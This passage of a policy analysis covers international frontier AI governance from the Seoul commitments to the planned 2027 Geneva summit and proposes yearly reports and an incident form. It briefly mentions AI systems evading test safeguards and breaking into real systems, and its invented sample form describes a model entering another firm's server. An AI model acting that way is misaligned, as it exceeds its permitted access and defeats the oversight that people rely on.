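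Unlike the US-led plenaries on military AI, the network continued after the 2025 change of US president, most likely because its other members had institutes with their own staff and budgets. Those institutes had work to do together whether or not the US called a meeting.

### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which it would judge those risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both US and Chinese companies had joined.

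The companies were to publish safety frameworks explaining all this before the Paris summit. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A month later, 12 of the 20 had done so, ten of the original sixteen and two of the four latecomers, according to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. IBM and Samsung had published documents that fell short of a framework. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published nothing of the kind. In November 2025 the paper on China still counted eight companies without a framework.

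Selection matters less here than for the military declarations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, but the other 17 companies did not, and nine of them later published one. Over half of the frameworks known by late 2025 dated from that year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several came out in the week of the deadline. Companies under public pressure might have published eventually, but they are unlikely to have chosen the same week without the deadline. This is better evidence that a non-binding text changed what its supporters did than anything in the record on drones or military AI.

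*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the frameworks on 65 criteria, from how a company identifies risks to who inside it is responsible. The scores were low. Many promises were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

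Some frameworks had escape clauses from the start. In *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, the maker of a public tracker of the Seoul commitments complained that two companies seemed to have left themselves free to drop their promises if rivals did worse. At least two of the earliest frameworks have since become looser. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while others carried on. Both changes weaken the most demanding promise made at Seoul, and the reasoning resembles the US government's on drone exports.

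Governments did not check on any of this at the next summit. Bruun and colleagues note that some people regretted that the Paris programme gave companies no clear opportunity to report on their commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

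### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026) and are to give the dialogue a summary of the evidence every year. Governments, companies and academics attended the dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026), and a second is due in New York in 2027.

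Neither body can set rules, so these first results are an appointed panel, a meeting and a date for another. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, argued in September that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists (Finlay 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The United States rejected the dialogue before it started, telling the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Mills reports that 29 countries had joined it at its launch in July 2026.

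### Proposals since September 2026

Governments have made frequent new proposals on frontier AI since September 2026. At that month's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 21 September Finland and Norway published a call endorsed by leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and breaking into real systems. Its supporters want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.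 *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a call for binding oversight, which goes further than the text.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that governments should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty, like the one on climate change, would set principles and create institutions first and leave detailed rules for later. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework.

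France returned to non-binding texts on 9 November, when President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US treasury secretary took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The following day, dozens of countries joined a French declaration on protecting children from AI (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026).

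The participants in the Paris call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Developers promised to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and an outsider could check whether a government has opened one. But the call sets no deadline or next meeting and assigns nobody to write the standard format. On sharing news of incidents, the participants only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. The call contains no shared risk limits, though the deadline governments set at Seoul for proposing them passed 21 months earlier.

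The latest text is the Bridgetown Call to Action, from a summit that Barbados and the UN held on 23 November. It mainly urges governments and funders to invest in AI capacity in developing countries. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so the deadline will fall under his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, argue that the choice of that successor is critical. Britain, another sponsor, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale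 de l'IA* (2026).

The fifth AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, and public consultations will precede it (BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). In February the Swiss president said that the summit would focus on international law and that Switzerland would work closely with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). The government's August announcement does not mention law.

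### How far the comparison with weapons holds

A government that promises to use armed drones carefully can order its pilots to do so, because its air force owns the drones. Frontier models belong to companies, so a government that endorses a text on testing them has to pass a law or persuade the company before the text has any effect. Nine of the 12 companies on METR's list are American, which means most governments at a summit are making promises about firms outside their jurisdiction.

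Governments at the AI summits have one form of influence that the drone declaration's supporters lacked, because AI firms want access to their markets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the binding AI Act. By January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had joined it. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had joined. Mistral had missed the deadline set at the Seoul summit, and the prospect of EU law seems to have influenced it more than the summit did.

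Civilian AI is also easier to inspect. Anyone can question a public chatbot, and researchers can download and test an open model. Nobody outside an army can do that with its targeting software. This is why independent groups could score the company frameworks within months, while the working groups on military AI have given outsiders nothing to score. The advantage is smaller for models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release, because outsiders then depend on what the developer tells them, as they do with a defence ministry.

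The third difference, which makes the AI summits weaker than the military series, is that their theme changes with the host. REAIM has kept one subject across three hosts. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes how the AI summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley to development and inclusion in New Delhi. Having several hosts kept the meetings going, as the military cases would suggest, but a new theme each time let each host ignore what the previous summit had promised.

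### What each design feature would change

The ten military cases are too few to show that any one feature causes follow-through. But most of these features are easy to adopt, and there is also some evidence from the summits themselves.

Two promises made at the Seoul summit were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original companies kept theirs by then or within weeks, but governments did not produce their proposals on thresholds. Each company had to publish its own document, and trackers listed the missing ones by name. Governments had promised a joint text that no single government was responsible for writing. A Geneva text could ask each endorsing government to publish a short report by, say, 1 March each year on what it had done about the previous summit's promises. The host could open the summit with those reports, so that earlier promises would still be followed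 up when the theme changed.

Each government could name the office that is responsible for frontier AI and publish its contact details within six months. Members of the institutes' network could do so at once. Many of the 88 countries and organisations in New Delhi have no such institute. Their office might be one official in a ministry, but other governments would know whom to call about a dangerous model.

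The September call, the Paris call and Guterres's remarks in Bridgetown all supported more openness about serious incidents, but none included a form for reporting them. Such a form could be short. The entries here are invented.

| Question on the form | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Whose system was it? | Company A, a model not yet released |
| When did staff find out, and when did they report it? | 3 March and 5 March |
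| What happened? | During a security test, the model entered a server belonging to another firm |
| How serious was it, on the agreed scale? | Level 2 of 4 |
| Which safeguard failed? | Network isolation, because of a wrong setting |
| Who has had a warning? | The firm, the national institute and two other developers |

If three developers reported the same wrong setting in a year, the institutes would know what to look for in everyone else's tests. Developers with nothing to report would file a one-line return saying so, as members of the Hague Code on missiles do, so that a missing report would not be mistaken for having nothing to report. Companies will worry that reporting could expose them to lawsuits or help attackers. Sending the reports to the institutes in confidence and publishing only a yearly count would address much of that concern.

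The past, present and next hosts could jointly run a small secretariat that continues from one summit to the next, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates already plan to cooperate. It would mainly keep the list of promises and collect the reports. It need not cost much, judging by the budget for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Sharing the scientific report's secretariat among several governments would help it last too.

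Bringing in the main producers is harder, and changes in wording will not achieve it. The Paris call included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, though all five had made the Seoul commitments. Reviewing those commitments may therefore achieve more than asking for new ones.

A summit text could help existing outside monitors by asking companies to keep every earlier version of a framework online with a list of changes. A company could still loosen its promises, but the change would be public.

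### Whether another loose declaration is worth having

The strongest argument for loose texts is that more states will sign them. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and a summit that insisted on inspections would probably lose both. Loose texts can also lead to law. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks for themselves, the Seoul commitments led more companies to adopt them, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation now builds on them. A California law of September 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The summit may be only partly responsible, since the three leading laboratories already had frameworks, but it left legislators with more examples to work from.

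The argument against issuing more non-binding texts is that each one takes up the time of the few officials and leaders who might otherwise work on something firmer. Governments issued or endorsed four such texts on AI in the nine weeks from 21 September to 23 November 2026. Five of the nine governments on the longer list for the Paris call had endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call seven weeks earlier, and they agreed again that incident reporting mattered when they could have spent those weeks writing a form for reporting incidents.

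Attention to AI is growing, so another declaration does not necessarily displace a treaty. For most of the period since Bletchley, there was no treaty on frontier AI safety to displace. The risk is greater now that Singapore and Türkiye have raised the idea of a legal framework and the secretary-general has asked for a multilateral one by November 2027. If a Geneva declaration repeated New Delhi's, reluctant governments could point to it instead of agreeing to a legal framework. If it set up the yearly reports and the incident form, it would still be non-binding, but it would give the negotiators of any later convention a working system to start from.
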